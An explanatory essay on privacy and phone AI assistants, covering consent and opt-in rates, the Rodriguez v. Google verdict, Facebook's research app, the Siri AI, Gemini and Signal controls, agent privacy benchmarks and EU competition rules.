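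But the raw data now leaves the phone. Google tells users on its help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". That describes the old system well. Under the new one, Google's servers receive the training data, though Google says it can't read it. People now have to rely on the hardware as well as the mathematics, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware has known weaknesses. Google can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, and it doesn't guarantee that the keys will be destroyed by the deadline.

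Google uses similar servers to learn how people use AI features. Cheu and colleagues describe how an AI model on such a server sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, so that Google sees only noisy totals for each topic. The epsilon limit applies to each upload separately, so someone who uploads many transcripts has less protection. An attacker might also learn something from the size of the encrypted files or from how long the server takes to process them.

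### Why these methods can't hide data from an assistant

All of these methods work because the company doesn't need to know anything about a particular person, but a digital assistant does. If a woman asks her assistant whether she can meet her sister on Thursday, it has to read her real calendar. With the noise from the randomised response example, it would give the wrong answer a quarter of the time, and the errors couldn't be averaged out across many people because the question is only about her.

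According to Apple's privacy page, Apple applies differential privacy to the trends it collects from people who share analytics, while its AI features use upcoming calendar events and other information from people's apps to carry out requests. The assistant sees that data without added noise. When a company says that its assistant uses differential privacy, it is usually describing how it improves the product, and the assistant may still read everything on the screen.

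## Does opting in give people real control?

An assistant can't work with blurred or noisy data about its owner, so the companies that make assistants rely mainly on asking for consent. The owner reads a short description of a feature and taps a button to turn it on. The company treats that tap as consent to whatever the feature does from then on.

There is a good case for asking people before collecting their data. One woman might be glad if her phone detected a clinic appointment and reminded her when to leave, while another would hate the idea, and the company can't tell who would want it. An opt-in lets each of them decide before collection starts. Under an opt-out, the company starts collecting straight away and treats anyone who doesn't object as having agreed.

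### What happens when companies have to ask

More people share data under an opt-out than under an opt-in, which *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* attributes to status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are. Apple's switch from opt-out to opt-in amounts to a worldwide test. Until April 2021, an app could read an iPhone's advertising code unless the owner had blocked this in the settings. Since then, apps have had to ask first, through a prompt called App Tracking Transparency (ATT), whether they may track the owner across other companies' apps and websites.

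Adjust, a company that measures advertising for app makers, publishes the share of people who opt in. The first two figures below come from AppleMagazine's *App Tracking Transparency*, which credits them to Adjust. The others come from Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) and *Mobile App Use Grew Globally In 2025 With Continued Move To Multi-Platform* (2026).

| Period | Share who allowed tracking |
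|---|---|
| May 2021 | 16% |
| Mid-2022 | 25% |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 34% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 34.5% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 35% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 38% |

Most people still refuse tracking when they see Apple's prompt, though the rate varies by app and country. In 2025, half of the people who saw the prompt in Brazil agreed, compared with 27% in Australia. AppleMagazine cites a research paper which found that the prompt reduced opt-in rates in the United States by nearly 55%.

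These percentages leave out anyone who has set their iPhone to block all such requests. If one owner in five had done so, 38% of the rest would be only about 30% of all owners. Adjust's competitor AppsFlyer has higher figures, just under 51% for France and 47% for Germany, according to IT Brief UK. AppsFlyer also excludes people who never see the prompt, so the gap probably comes from something else, such as which apps each company measures.

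The prompt also changed what app makers did. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared iPhone apps from before and after the change. In both groups, about half contained the software needed to read the advertising code. But only 24.7% of the newer apps had declared that they might ask for permission, and the rest could no longer read the advertising code on an up-to-date iPhone. Many people therefore gained some protection without being asked.

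Apple's opt-in requirement seems to have done app makers little harm. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared Apple's store with Google's. The number of new apps on Apple's store dropped sharply at first but recovered within weeks. Apps contained about 0.09 fewer advertising code packages each, against an average of 1.1, so most of that code remained. Cheyre and colleagues caution that advertisers may have found other ways to recognise people. When someone refuses tracking, the app loses access to one identifier but can still record what the person does inside it.

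### Can anyone validly agree to continuous capture?

Under the GDPR, consent in the EU must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The GDPR also lets companies handle data without consent for certain other reasons, such as carrying out a contract. But a separate EU rule generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's phone, unless the person has asked for a service that strictly needs the information.

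Suppose a company offers an assistant that reads the screen all day and sends some of what it finds to the company's servers. The company can easily get unambiguous consent, because tapping "Turn on" signals agreement clearly enough, though a box the company ticked in advance doesn't. For sensitive data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, consent must also be explicit, and the assistant will eventually come across all three. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that data counts as sensitive if someone can deduce this kind of information from it, so even the name of a clinic's app might qualify.

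Consent is freely given if the person can refuse without losing out. Consent to the assistant would meet that test if the rest of the phone worked without it. It would be much more doubtful if an employer supplied the phone, because staff may not feel able to say no, or if the company required background reading for a feature that doesn't need it, such as setting an alarm by voice.

Consent is specific only if it covers a stated purpose. For example, a company could promise to use screen data only to make suggestions to the phone's owner, and ask again before using it to train a model. A phrase like "to improve your experience" is not specific enough, since it could cover almost anything.

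The requirement that consent be informed is harder to meet. The company has to tell the person what it will collect, which is whatever appears on their screen. That description is accurate but very hard to weigh up, because neither the woman in the earlier example nor the company knows whether next month's screens will show a test result or a friend's account of a divorce.

Withdrawing consent by turning the feature off may take one tap, but it doesn't make the earlier collection unlawful. The person can ask the company to erase the data, though the company may already have drawn conclusions from it. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, an essay by a campaign group, raises the question of whether an assistant forgets anything once someone has revoked its access. It also describes the first version of Microsoft's Recall, which took snapshots of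 the screen on Windows computers. Messages that people had deleted from their email or messaging apps stayed in Recall's database. After a backlash, Microsoft made Recall opt-in.

A company could probably get valid consent to record phone use continuously if it used the data for very few purposes and kept it only briefly. But *A Fait Accompli?* (2021) found that very few Android apps gave people a genuine choice about tracking, which suggested widespread breaches of EU and UK privacy law.

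### What do people understand when they agree?

The best-known evidence comes from an old study, *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed all the permissions an app requested before people installed it, and they had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

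Android has since moved to asking for permission when an app first needs it, which is harder to miss, but people still struggle to tell what they're allowing. Bingyu Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* that only 6.1% of users could work out from the phone's own explanation what a group of permissions covered.

How a company words the question also affects the answer. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) surveyed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain, showing each person one of two prompts at random. The first was the prompt Apple requires in other companies' apps, and the second was the one it uses for personalised ads in its own. Apple chose the wording of both. People who saw the first were 12.4 percentage points less likely to agree. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since the first prompt asks about tracking across companies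 and the second asks about one company's ads. Because this was a survey, people's answers also had no real consequences for them.

App makers can't rewrite Apple's question, but they can choose when it appears and what people see just before it. In education apps, the share of people who agreed doubled from 7% to 14% between 2023 and 2025, which Adjust credits to better introductions and clearer screens before the prompt. If Adjust is right, these changes may have helped more people understand the benefits of the same tracking, or they may have been more persuasive. The opt-in rates can't show which.

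After opting in, people can forget that they are being tracked. Schmitt and colleagues describe a study in which 19 American teenagers let an app log which other apps they used for about a month. The teenagers reported few privacy concerns and largely forgot the app was there. Researchers count this as a success, because people who feel watched behave differently. But it also means that for most of the month the teenagers weren't deciding to be recorded. The study is too small to show how often this happens, but an assistant that runs quietly for years gives people far longer to forget.

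### What nobody can foresee

Better explanations wouldn't give people full control. The lawyer Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even a careful, well-informed person couldn't manage privacy one agreement at a time. There are too many companies to keep track of, and much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data that seem trivial on their own.

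For example, a taxi app records that a woman went to a certain street at nine on Tuesday, a calendar app records that she blocked out the morning, and analytics code records that she opened a clinic's app. She could reasonably agree to each of these. But a company that obtained all three records could work out a good deal about her appointment, and none of the consent prompts covered that.

In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued that a notice short enough for people to read leaves out details that matter, such as who else gets the data and what they might do with it, while hardly anyone will read a notice that includes them. They also argued that people who agree to share their data give away information about those who don't. For example, a company can use volunteers' answers to guess the traits of people who refused to volunteer.

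Solove didn't conclude that the law should do away with consent, because forbidding whatever people can't properly weigh up would take away choices that some of them want. He called this problem the consent dilemma.

### When "off" didn't mean off: Rodriguez v. Google

Google accounts have a setting called Web & App Activity. In 2020 Anibal Rodriguez and others sued Google on behalf of people who had turned the setting off. Google had kept collecting data about what these people did in other companies' apps, many of which contain Google's analytics code, and it used the data to show advertisers whether their ads were working.

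Google said it had disclosed that it kept collecting data after people turned the setting off. Its lawyers argued that turning it off meant Google would anonymise the data and still use it for overall statistics. Anyone who switched it off saw an "Are you sure?" screen with a link to more information about what Google continued to collect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025). Google also stressed that it hadn't leaked or sold anything.

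The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' evidence from inside Google. A survey that Google had commissioned showed that people expected the switch to stop Google from saving their activity. In one email, an employee called the wording "very deceptive", and another document described it as "intentionally vague". Rodriguez testified that he used apps to manage sleep apnoea, watch cameras in his home and look for work. He minded less about the shopping app Target, but said that if he had told Google not to collect data, he expected it not to.

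In September 2025 the jury rejected Google's defence that users had consented and found the company liable for invasion of privacy and intrusion upon seclusion, a similar claim under California law. It cleared Google of breaking a state computer-access law. The jury awarded about $425.7 million to a class of 98 million people, but no punitive damages. The plaintiffs had sought about $31 billion.

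The jury was split almost evenly at first. Dinzeo and Swift (2025), in *Google loses major US privacy case*, report that the jurors came to distinguish between permission and consent. In their view, people who accepted Google's privacy policy had given permission for what was in the fine print, which they were responsible for reading. Consent required more, and turning the switch off showed that they hadn't given it. The jurors thought Google should have said prominently that it would collect data whatever the setting. When asked whether he would now turn the setting off, the presiding juror said they now knew that it didn't matter.

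The plaintiffs then asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to order Google to stop collecting the data, delete what it had and hand over $2.36 billion in profits. On January 30, 2026, he refused all three requests. He reasoned that collecting the data wasn't illegal in itself, but that Google had broken the law by misleading people about it. Since the trial, Google had added a notice to its settings page saying it can collect data not associated with a user's account, whatever settings they choose. Seeborg thought this cured the main problem. He wrote that under the new wording Google might or might not collect the data, but "either way, the user has no say".

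The case therefore made Google more honest but didn't give people a switch that works. Knowing about the collection doesn't help much either, because the code sits inside other companies' apps and few people could tell which ones. Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M* reports the lawyers' share. After that is deducted, an equal split across the whole class would give each person less than $3.

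Google also argued that pseudonymous data can't support a finding of highly offensive conduct, which both privacy claims required, and cited an appeal court ruling in favour of Microsoft over similar analytics. Seeborg rejected this argument in late August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026). He held that the contents of the data couldn't be separated from Google's assurance that it wouldn't collect them, and noted that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading people. MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026) reports that he also denied the plaintiffs' request for a new trial. Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so an appeal court could still overturn the verdict.

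The plaintiffs could point to a switch and show that data kept flowing after they had used it. Users of an AI assistant may find that much harder to show. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* describes a lawsuit claiming that Google secretly used Gemini to track people's emails, chats and video calls. The judge dismissed it partly because these plaintiffs hadn't been specific enough about what data Google had accessed, but allowed them to try again.

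### Paid to be watched: Facebook's research app

In January 2019 TechCrunch reported that since 2016 Facebook had been paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app called Facebook Research. Facebook recruited many of them through companies that test apps. The app sent the phone's internet traffic through Facebook's servers. It also had people install a root certificate, which made the phone trust Facebook to vouch for websites and apps. With the certificate, Facebook could read much of the traffic that encryption would normally have hidden.

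Will Strafach, a security researcher who examined the app for TechCrunch, said it could let Facebook collect data including private messages, emails, web searches and browsing activity. Outsiders don't know how much of this access Facebook used. The programme also asked people to send screenshots of their Amazon order pages.

Consent to Facebook's research app was unusually strong. Facebook asked first, told people that it was research, paid them and let them leave. It said that there was nothing secret about the app and that the teenagers had provided signed parental consent forms. But the people who signed up would have needed to know what a root certificate does to understand what they were selling. Facebook also changed its account of how many were teenagers. It first said fewer than 5%, and later told a US senator that the figure was about 18% over the programme's whole life, counting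 people who had left.

Apple ended the iPhone version for a reason that had little to do with consent. Facebook had avoided the App Store's review by distributing the app through a scheme meant only for companies' own employees. Apple revoked Facebook's access to the scheme, which also stopped Facebook's internal iPhone apps from working for a while. If Facebook had followed the distribution rules, the participants' agreement might well have been enough for the programme to continue.

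The plaintiffs in Rodriguez used Screenwise, a paid panel run by Google, to put a price on privacy. Its volunteers let Google see what they did online for about $3 per device per month. The jurors didn't accept that as a guide, reasoning that people who take such a deal don't much care about their data, while someone who turns a tracking setting off would charge far more. People who opt in may differ a lot from those who don't, so their willingness isn't good evidence of what everyone else would accept.

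### The people on the other side of the screen

None of the people who sent messages to Facebook's volunteers had given consent. The sister in the earlier example hadn't either, yet any screen-reading assistant on the woman's phone could see her question about Thursday. The sister's words are her own personal data, and the woman can't consent for her.

In the EU, the GDPR doesn't apply to what a woman does in private life with the messages she and her sister exchange, but it does apply to a company that handles them on her behalf. To process the sister's data, the company would need a legal ground other than the woman's consent, such as a legitimate interest that it has weighed against the sister's interests. US federal wiretap law generally lets one person in a conversation agree to someone else intercepting it, so the woman could agree without her sister having any say. California generally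 requires everyone's agreement if the conversation is confidential.

Refusing a screen-reading assistant does little to protect a person's messages, because the assistant can still read them on other people's phones. Suppose only one person in ten turns it on, and people decide independently. In a group chat of twelve, the chance that at least one of the other eleven has it on is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. That chance rises as more people use the assistant, so refusing it protects a person less.

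Asking all of someone's contacts for consent isn't practical, and a stranger's message reaches the screen before anyone could ask. Some messaging apps, such as Signal, try to block screen capture.

### Four ways to improve on a single yes

Companies can ask for permission when the data is needed instead of during setup. If an assistant asks to read a grocery list while the user is looking at it, she knows exactly what she is sharing. Such just-in-time prompts deal with much of the problem that people can't picture what they are agreeing to. Privacy International wants assistants to have only minimal, momentary access, with no "accept all" button.

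But a proactive assistant can't ask for consent each time it collects data. Software that took 2,500 snapshots a day, like the desktop recorder described earlier, would have to interrupt its user more than twice a minute over a 16-hour day. Privacy International also warns that companies that make assistants will be tempted to treat consent as friction and remove it, especially if they also make the phone's operating system.

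**Letting consent expire.** Android already withdraws permissions from apps that someone hasn't opened for a few months, and offers to grant some permissions for one use only. An assistant could stop reading the screen every month unless its owner renewed the permission, and show a few examples of what it had captured when it asked. This would help people who have forgotten they opted in. Status quo bias would then protect privacy, because the permission would lapse if the owner did nothing. It would do less for people who renew out of habit, and nothing for the sister.

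Some legal duties apply whatever people have agreed to. Under the GDPR, a company must collect no more data than it needs for its purpose, even with valid consent. Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data even if the person agrees. In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove proposed that the law should treat most privacy consent as doubtful. Consent would still allow a company to use data, but the company would have to be loyal to people, respect their reasonable expectations and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks.

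Duties like these protect people who didn't read the notice or couldn't foresee what the company would infer, and they can also cover people nobody asked. In Rodriguez, Seeborg let the collection continue once Google had described it accurately. A duty to collect only what a service needs would have raised the question of whether Google needed the data of people who had switched the setting off. But someone has to enforce the duties and decide what "needs" means, and a strict answer could take away a feature that users like.

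Nissenbaum developed a test called contextual integrity, which she set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010). It is used to check whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from, not only whether someone agreed to it. The check covers whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves.

The sister tells the woman about her divorce, for example, and trusts her to keep it private. If an assistant sends the conversation to a company to improve its model, the information reaches a new recipient on different terms, even if the woman agreed. If the assistant only reminds the woman to call her sister on Thursday, and nothing leaves the phone, the flow of information is much closer to what the sister expected. The test therefore accounts for other people's data, which the owner's consent can't do. It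 would also have counted against Facebook's app, which gave a market research programme access to messages between friends.

For Nissenbaum, a new flow of information that departs from custom can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, as when a hospital starts sending a patient's scans to a specialist. This is harder to judge for assistants because few norms are settled yet. Some people already expect software to read their messages, since email providers have filtered spam for decades, while others would be appalled. Companies can also shift the norms by introducing a feature and waiting until people are used to it.

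## What can users, their contacts and app makers switch off?

As of late 2026, iPhone owners can block the assistant Siri AI from any app they choose. Android owners can choose which apps Google's assistant, Gemini, connects to, but not which apps it may see on the screen. App makers have less precise controls, and people can do almost nothing about an assistant on someone else's phone.

The table lists the main settings at the end of November 2026. Signal is an encrypted messaging app that began blocking assistants that month.

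| Setting | Before the owner changes anything | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded Apps (iPhone) | No apps excluded | Siri AI reading an app's content or its screen | The same conversation on a contact's phone |
| Connected Apps (Gemini) | Owner connects apps one by one | Gemini using an app's data directly | The app's notifications and screen |
| Device Assistance (Gemini) | Probably on for most people | Gemini reading notifications | The screen |
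| Screen context (Gemini) | Off | Gemini reading the screen automatically, in every app | Questions the owner asks about a screen |
| Block Siri AI (Signal on iPhone) | On | All screenshots of Signal | Files on the phone, and contacts' devices |
| Screen security (Signal on Android) | Comes on when Signal detects an assistant | All screenshots of Signal | The same, plus assistants that Signal can't detect |

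### Siri AI on the iPhone

Siri AI reached iPhones in beta with iOS 27 in September 2026. It shares a search box with Spotlight, so pulling down on the screen to find a contact now also opens Siri, according to *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

The first settings were hard to follow. Dormann (2026), a security researcher, reported that iOS 27 had removed the main switch for Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, and that the features came back on for people who had switched them off before updating. To turn off the writing tools, they had to open the Screen Time settings, turn on restrictions and find the Siri page inside them. The same page offered the older "Siri Classic", but Dormann couldn't tell whether choosing it would reduce the use of AI more than blocking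 individual features.

If Dormann is right, Apple overrode some people's earlier choice. Someone who had declined Apple Intelligence in the spring would have had to notice the change and decline again in a different place.

Keeping Siri AI out of one app was also awkward. Each app had its own page of Siri settings, where the owner could turn off "Learn from this App" (Adorno, 2026, *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever*). Another switch kept an app's contents out of search. But neither users nor app makers could block onscreen awareness, which lets Siri answer questions about whatever is on the display, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). The woman in the earlier example could have kept her appointments out of Siri's search results, but Siri could still have read any appointment that was on the screen when she called it up.

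Apple changed this on October 26 with iOS 27.2, which added a list called Excluded Apps. The owner opens Siri in Settings, taps Excluded Apps and picks from the apps on the phone. Apple's release notes describe the list as a way to choose which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. Excluding an app also turns off onscreen awareness for it.

The EFF had campaigned for a setting like this, even if people lost some features by using it. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, explains that many AI features need cloud processing, so the contents of a secure messaging app could leave the phone without the owner's knowledge. But someone who excludes Messages can no longer have Siri AI read out a text or reply to it. According to BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* (2026), excluding Mail or WhatsApp may stop Siri from drafting emails or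 sending messages in that app, and the app may also disappear from search.

The list excludes whole apps, so the woman can't exclude only the conversation with her sister. She must either keep Siri out of all her messages or let it read every one. Excluding an app also doesn't protect information saved from it to another app. If she takes a screenshot of a chat and saves it to Photos, Siri AI can probably find it there unless she has excluded Photos too.

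The same update also lets Siri AI draw on photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemails, Safari's browsing history and its own past conversations. Installing iOS 27.2 without opening the settings therefore gave the assistant access to more data than before, though users could reduce that access with the new list.

iPhone owners also can't choose to use only the AI features that run on the phone itself. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organisation could allow Apple Intelligence on that condition. An Apple product manager replied that there was no way to do so, although organisations could manage or turn off individual features. Samsung has offered such an option for its own phones, and the EFF wants Apple and Google to follow. Until they do, excluding an app is the more dependable way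 to keep its contents on the phone, because Siri can't send Apple's servers something it hasn't read.

### Gemini on Android

According to Google, people can turn AI features on or off, in whole or in part, and must confirm any purchase before Gemini makes it. Google has also promised a setting, due later in 2026, to allow Gemini to operate specific apps. It says that outside experts audit key parts of the security software and that anyone can inspect the code.

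By the time Magic Cue shows a suggestion, it has already read the data behind it. Google says that people decide whether to share their data, in some cases through actions such as tapping a suggestion, but the tap only decides what happens to the suggestion.

Gemini can access an app's contents in three main ways, each with a separate control. The first is Connected Apps, a list where people choose which apps Gemini may use directly. Klosowski likes that people have to opt in, but finds the process less intuitive than it could be. Signal doesn't support this kind of access, so it isn't on the list.

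Some phone features are on by default, so users have to opt out. Malwarebytes' *No thanks* reports that Google emailed Android users in 2025 to say that Gemini would soon be able to help them use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp. The change would take effect on July 7 unless users turned it off, whether or not they had let Google keep a history of their Gemini use. Google left the features off for anyone who had already disabled them.

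Gemini can also read notifications, which often contain the message itself, once a setting called Device Assistance is on. Gemini needs the same setting for basic jobs such as setting a timer, so the EFF thinks most people already have it on. Gemini's settings don't let people use it for timers while stopping it from reading their notifications. They could hide the text of messages in each app's notification settings, but then they wouldn't see it on the lock screen either.

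The third control, Screen context, sets whether Gemini may read the display automatically. In early November, *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* described one switch for screen and app data. By the end of the month there were two, one for text and one for screenshots, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). Neither can be set for individual apps, so a person who doesn't want Gemini to read their banking app has to turn off automatic reading everywhere. The feature worked only in English at the time, so many Android users couldn't turn it on.

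After turning it off, the owner can still ask Gemini about a particular screen, and Gemini then reads that screen. This works much like a just-in-time prompt, and the owner loses only the convenience of not having to ask.

These settings control what Gemini can read from now on. To see what it has already done, people will have to wait for a log that Google plans to add to Android's Privacy Dashboard. Google announced the log in May 2026 but gave no release date, according to Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* (2026). Going by Google's description, the log would show the woman that an assistant had used her messaging app on Tuesday, but not which conversation it had read. It would go back only 24 hours, so if she checked it once a week, she would miss six days out of seven.

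### How Signal blocks assistants

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which means only the phones and computers of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. But the messages have to be readable on the screen, so an assistant that reads the screen can see them without breaking the encryption.

On November 20, 2026, Signal announced that it would block assistants from capturing its chats. Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), argued in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that assistants built into the operating system were an "existential threat" to Signal, because it can't control what happens to a message after an assistant has captured it. In 2025, Signal had similarly blocked Microsoft's Recall from taking screenshots of chats on Windows.

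Signal has no way to tell a phone "let my user take a screenshot, but not the assistant". It can only block screenshots altogether, and it does this differently on each system:

- **iPhone.** On iOS 27, Signal blocks all screenshots from the start, including the small preview that appears when someone switches between apps. The setting is called Block Siri AI.
- **Android.** Signal waits until it detects an assistant trying to read its screen. It then turns on a setting called Screen security, which blocks all screenshots until the user turns it off.
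- **Mac.** Signal blocks nothing, because it hasn't found a reliable way to prevent screenshots there. It advises people to add Signal to the Mac's own Excluded Apps list.

Signal would have liked to block screenshots from the start on Android too, but on many Android phones other than Google's Pixels it can't detect failed attempts to take one. Users wouldn't know why their screenshots weren't working. Signal therefore blocks screenshots only when an assistant is active, and shows a prompt that lets the user undo the block.

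Android users can also turn on Screen security themselves before any assistant appears. This is safer, since Signal says it can't detect assistants on every version of Android.

The block also stops ordinary users from taking screenshots of their chats, which they might do to keep an address, show a friend a joke or record a threat. To take one, they have to turn the protection off, which opens their chats to assistants again. On Android, Signal doesn't repeat its prompt for 90 days after someone has dismissed the protection, so a person who turned it off for one screenshot could easily forget to turn it back on for months.

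The protection is also incomplete, as Whittaker acknowledges. Even with screenshots blocked, an assistant might find Signal's data in files stored on the phone. On an iPhone, the owner can also instruct Siri not to read Signal at all by putting it on Apple's Excluded Apps list. This works separately from Signal's own screenshot setting, so each covers some of what the other might miss.

Blocking by default still has an advantage over Apple's list because it protects people who never change their settings. Few people will ever open the Excluded Apps page, for the same reason that few changed their tracking settings before Apple made them choose. Everyone who updates Signal on an iPhone gets the block automatically, and *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) calls it a useful new barrier.

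Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, documented way to opt an app out of AI access through the screen, files, notifications and other routes, without breaking the app's normal functions. It has also asked for better documentation. Whittaker writes that Signal's engineers spent months doing forensic work on Android and iOS to find out how the assistants access an app's data. Whittaker argues that running the AI on specially protected servers wouldn't solve the problem, since Apple and Google would still decide how much privacy people get.

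Signal says it is cautiously optimistic because Google and Apple are talking to it. Neither has said publicly that it will agree. Microsoft and Google declined to comment to the news site The Record, and Apple didn't immediately respond.

There is a reasonable case against giving developers everything Signal wants. An opt-out for app makers would let a shop or an airline block an assistant that its customers want to use, perhaps because the assistant compares prices, and the customers would have no say. Apple's list leaves the decision to the phone's owner, but most owners won't use it. An opt-out that the owner could override would avoid the worst of both problems, and Signal's present block already works that way.

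### What a contact can do

Almost all of these settings protect only the phone they are on. If the sister uses Signal with every protection turned on and the woman turns hers off, an assistant on the woman's phone can read both sides of the conversation. The same happens if the woman reads the chat on a Mac and hasn't excluded Signal there. The sister gets no warning, and at best she can ask the woman which settings she uses, or choose an app like Signal that blocks assistants by default and hope the woman leaves the block on.

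*AI SNITCHES*, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, proposes giving contacts more power. Any participant could ban assistants from a private conversation, and the ban would be the default for direct messages. An assistant would have to appear in the chat as visibly as a human member, and it could send the conversation to a server only after everyone agreed.

These proposals address the problem that the owner's consent can't, but they would also create new ones. A blind person who relies on an assistant to read out and answer messages could lose that help because one member of a group objected. An exception for accessibility would be fair, but an app can't easily check who needs it. The operating system would also have to enforce any ban, so the proposals depend on the same companies that make the assistants.

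Requiring a notice when an assistant can read a chat would be easier to accept. The person using the assistant would lose nothing, and the sister could decide what to write knowing it was there. Message apps already show when the other person is typing, and a small notice about an assistant would be no more intrusive.

### Agents that use other permissions

Excluding an app from Siri or disconnecting it from Gemini does not affect a phone agent from another company. Whittaker cites Meta's Muse as an example of agents that ask for deep permissions during setup. Many of these agents use accessibility services.

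Signal's screenshot block does little against these agents, because an accessibility service can read the text on a screen without taking a screenshot. An app maker could try to hide the text from all accessibility services, but then blind users' screen readers could not read it either. The phone's owner can more simply turn the service off in Android's accessibility settings, though the agent then usually stops working.

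In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant could view the screen and tap through other companies' apps, for example to compare the price of the same product in several shops. It sent these taps using a system permission that only software approved by the phone's maker can hold, rather than through an ordinary accessibility service.

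App makers reacted within days. Users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, had logged them out or warned them about unusual activity, and some had similar trouble with shopping and payment apps. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then blocked it from operating banking and payment apps and restricted it in some games.

The episode shows that large app makers can keep agents out, even if the phone's maker is helping the agent, by watching for behaviour that doesn't look human and locking the account. Smaller ones, such as a clinic, probably can't. It is unclear how far privacy was the motive. An agent that reads a payment app is a security risk, but an agent that shops for people also skips the adverts and recommendations that shops rely on. The users who were logged out had chosen to use the assistant, and the app makers' security systems overrode that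 choice.

If neither the owner nor the app maker has blocked a screen, the last safeguard is the agent's own judgement. It could notice that a screen contains a password or a medical result, and ask before going on. *Mind the Third Eye!* (2025) introduced SAPA-Bench, which tests this with 7,138 situations from phone use, each labelled with the type of private information involved, how sensitive it is and where it appears. The researchers tested seven phone agents on them.

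Almost all of the agents recognised the risk and responded suitably less than 60% of the time, even when the researchers gave them explicit hints. The best, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so 67% of the time. Agents were better at noticing highly sensitive information than mildly sensitive information, but mildly sensitive details can together reveal a lot when an agent sees thousands of screens.

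These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher. But even a score of 95% would leave one sensitive screen in twenty without a warning. An agent also has to read a screen before it can recognise that the screen is private. If the model runs on a server, the screenshot has already left the phone by the time the agent asks the user. Asking can prevent a harmful action, such as pasting a test result into the wrong chat, but it can't prevent the data from being collected.

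### Opening Android to rival assistants

The settings for Gemini matter more widely because EU law will soon let other assistants have the same access. In July 2026 the European Commission decided that Google must open 11 Android features to competing AI services. The decision applies the Digital Markets Act, which is meant to stop the largest platforms from reserving parts of their systems for their own products.

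Google may require competitors to pass a certification for some of the features, but it can't require one for access to data from the screen and the microphone. A proactive assistant can't work without this data, so a certification scheme run by Google would let Google decide which of its rivals could build such an assistant. Access depends on the user's consent instead. Google has until August 2027 to open the screen-reading features.

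Google has appealed the decision, arguing that it would weaken privacy and security protections. The argument has some merit because consent is a weak safeguard for screen data. Without certification, a careless company could get the same access as a careful one if it persuaded people to tap "Allow".

But Google isn't a neutral judge of who can be trusted. It competes with the companies it would be certifying, and a jury found in 2025 that it had kept collecting data from people who had switched the collection off. Some rivals might also protect people better than Google does, for example by running their assistant entirely on the phone or by having no advertising business. People who prefer such an assistant can't use it on equal terms while only Gemini can read the screen automatically.

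Apple is in a similar dispute, which is why it has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU, where users can't choose to turn it on. Apple (2026) blamed EU regulators, saying they refused to work with it on solutions that preserve privacy and security, and gave no launch date. People in the EU can still use Siri AI on Macs and Apple's headset, which can hold the same messages and photos, so Apple can't think that Siri AI itself is too dangerous for them. The difference is probably legal, since the Digital Markets Act's duties cover the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not the Mac's.

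More competition will also mean more settings. By late 2027, an Android owner in the EU could have two or three assistants with permission to read the screen, each with its own list of apps and its own defaults. If the woman excluded her clinic's app from one of them, the others could still read it. The EFF has proposed a single setting for each app that every assistant would have to obey, which would let her exclude the clinic's app from all of them at once.

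## What does on-device processing protect against, and what does it leave open?

An assistant with on-device processing does its work on the phone, without sending what it reads to a server. This protects the data from anyone who would have got it from the company that sells the assistant. It doesn't protect the data from people who can get into the phone, and some information still leaves the phone even when the screen contents don't. Companies that sell such assistants are therefore wrong to suggest, as they often do, that on-device processing settles the privacy question.

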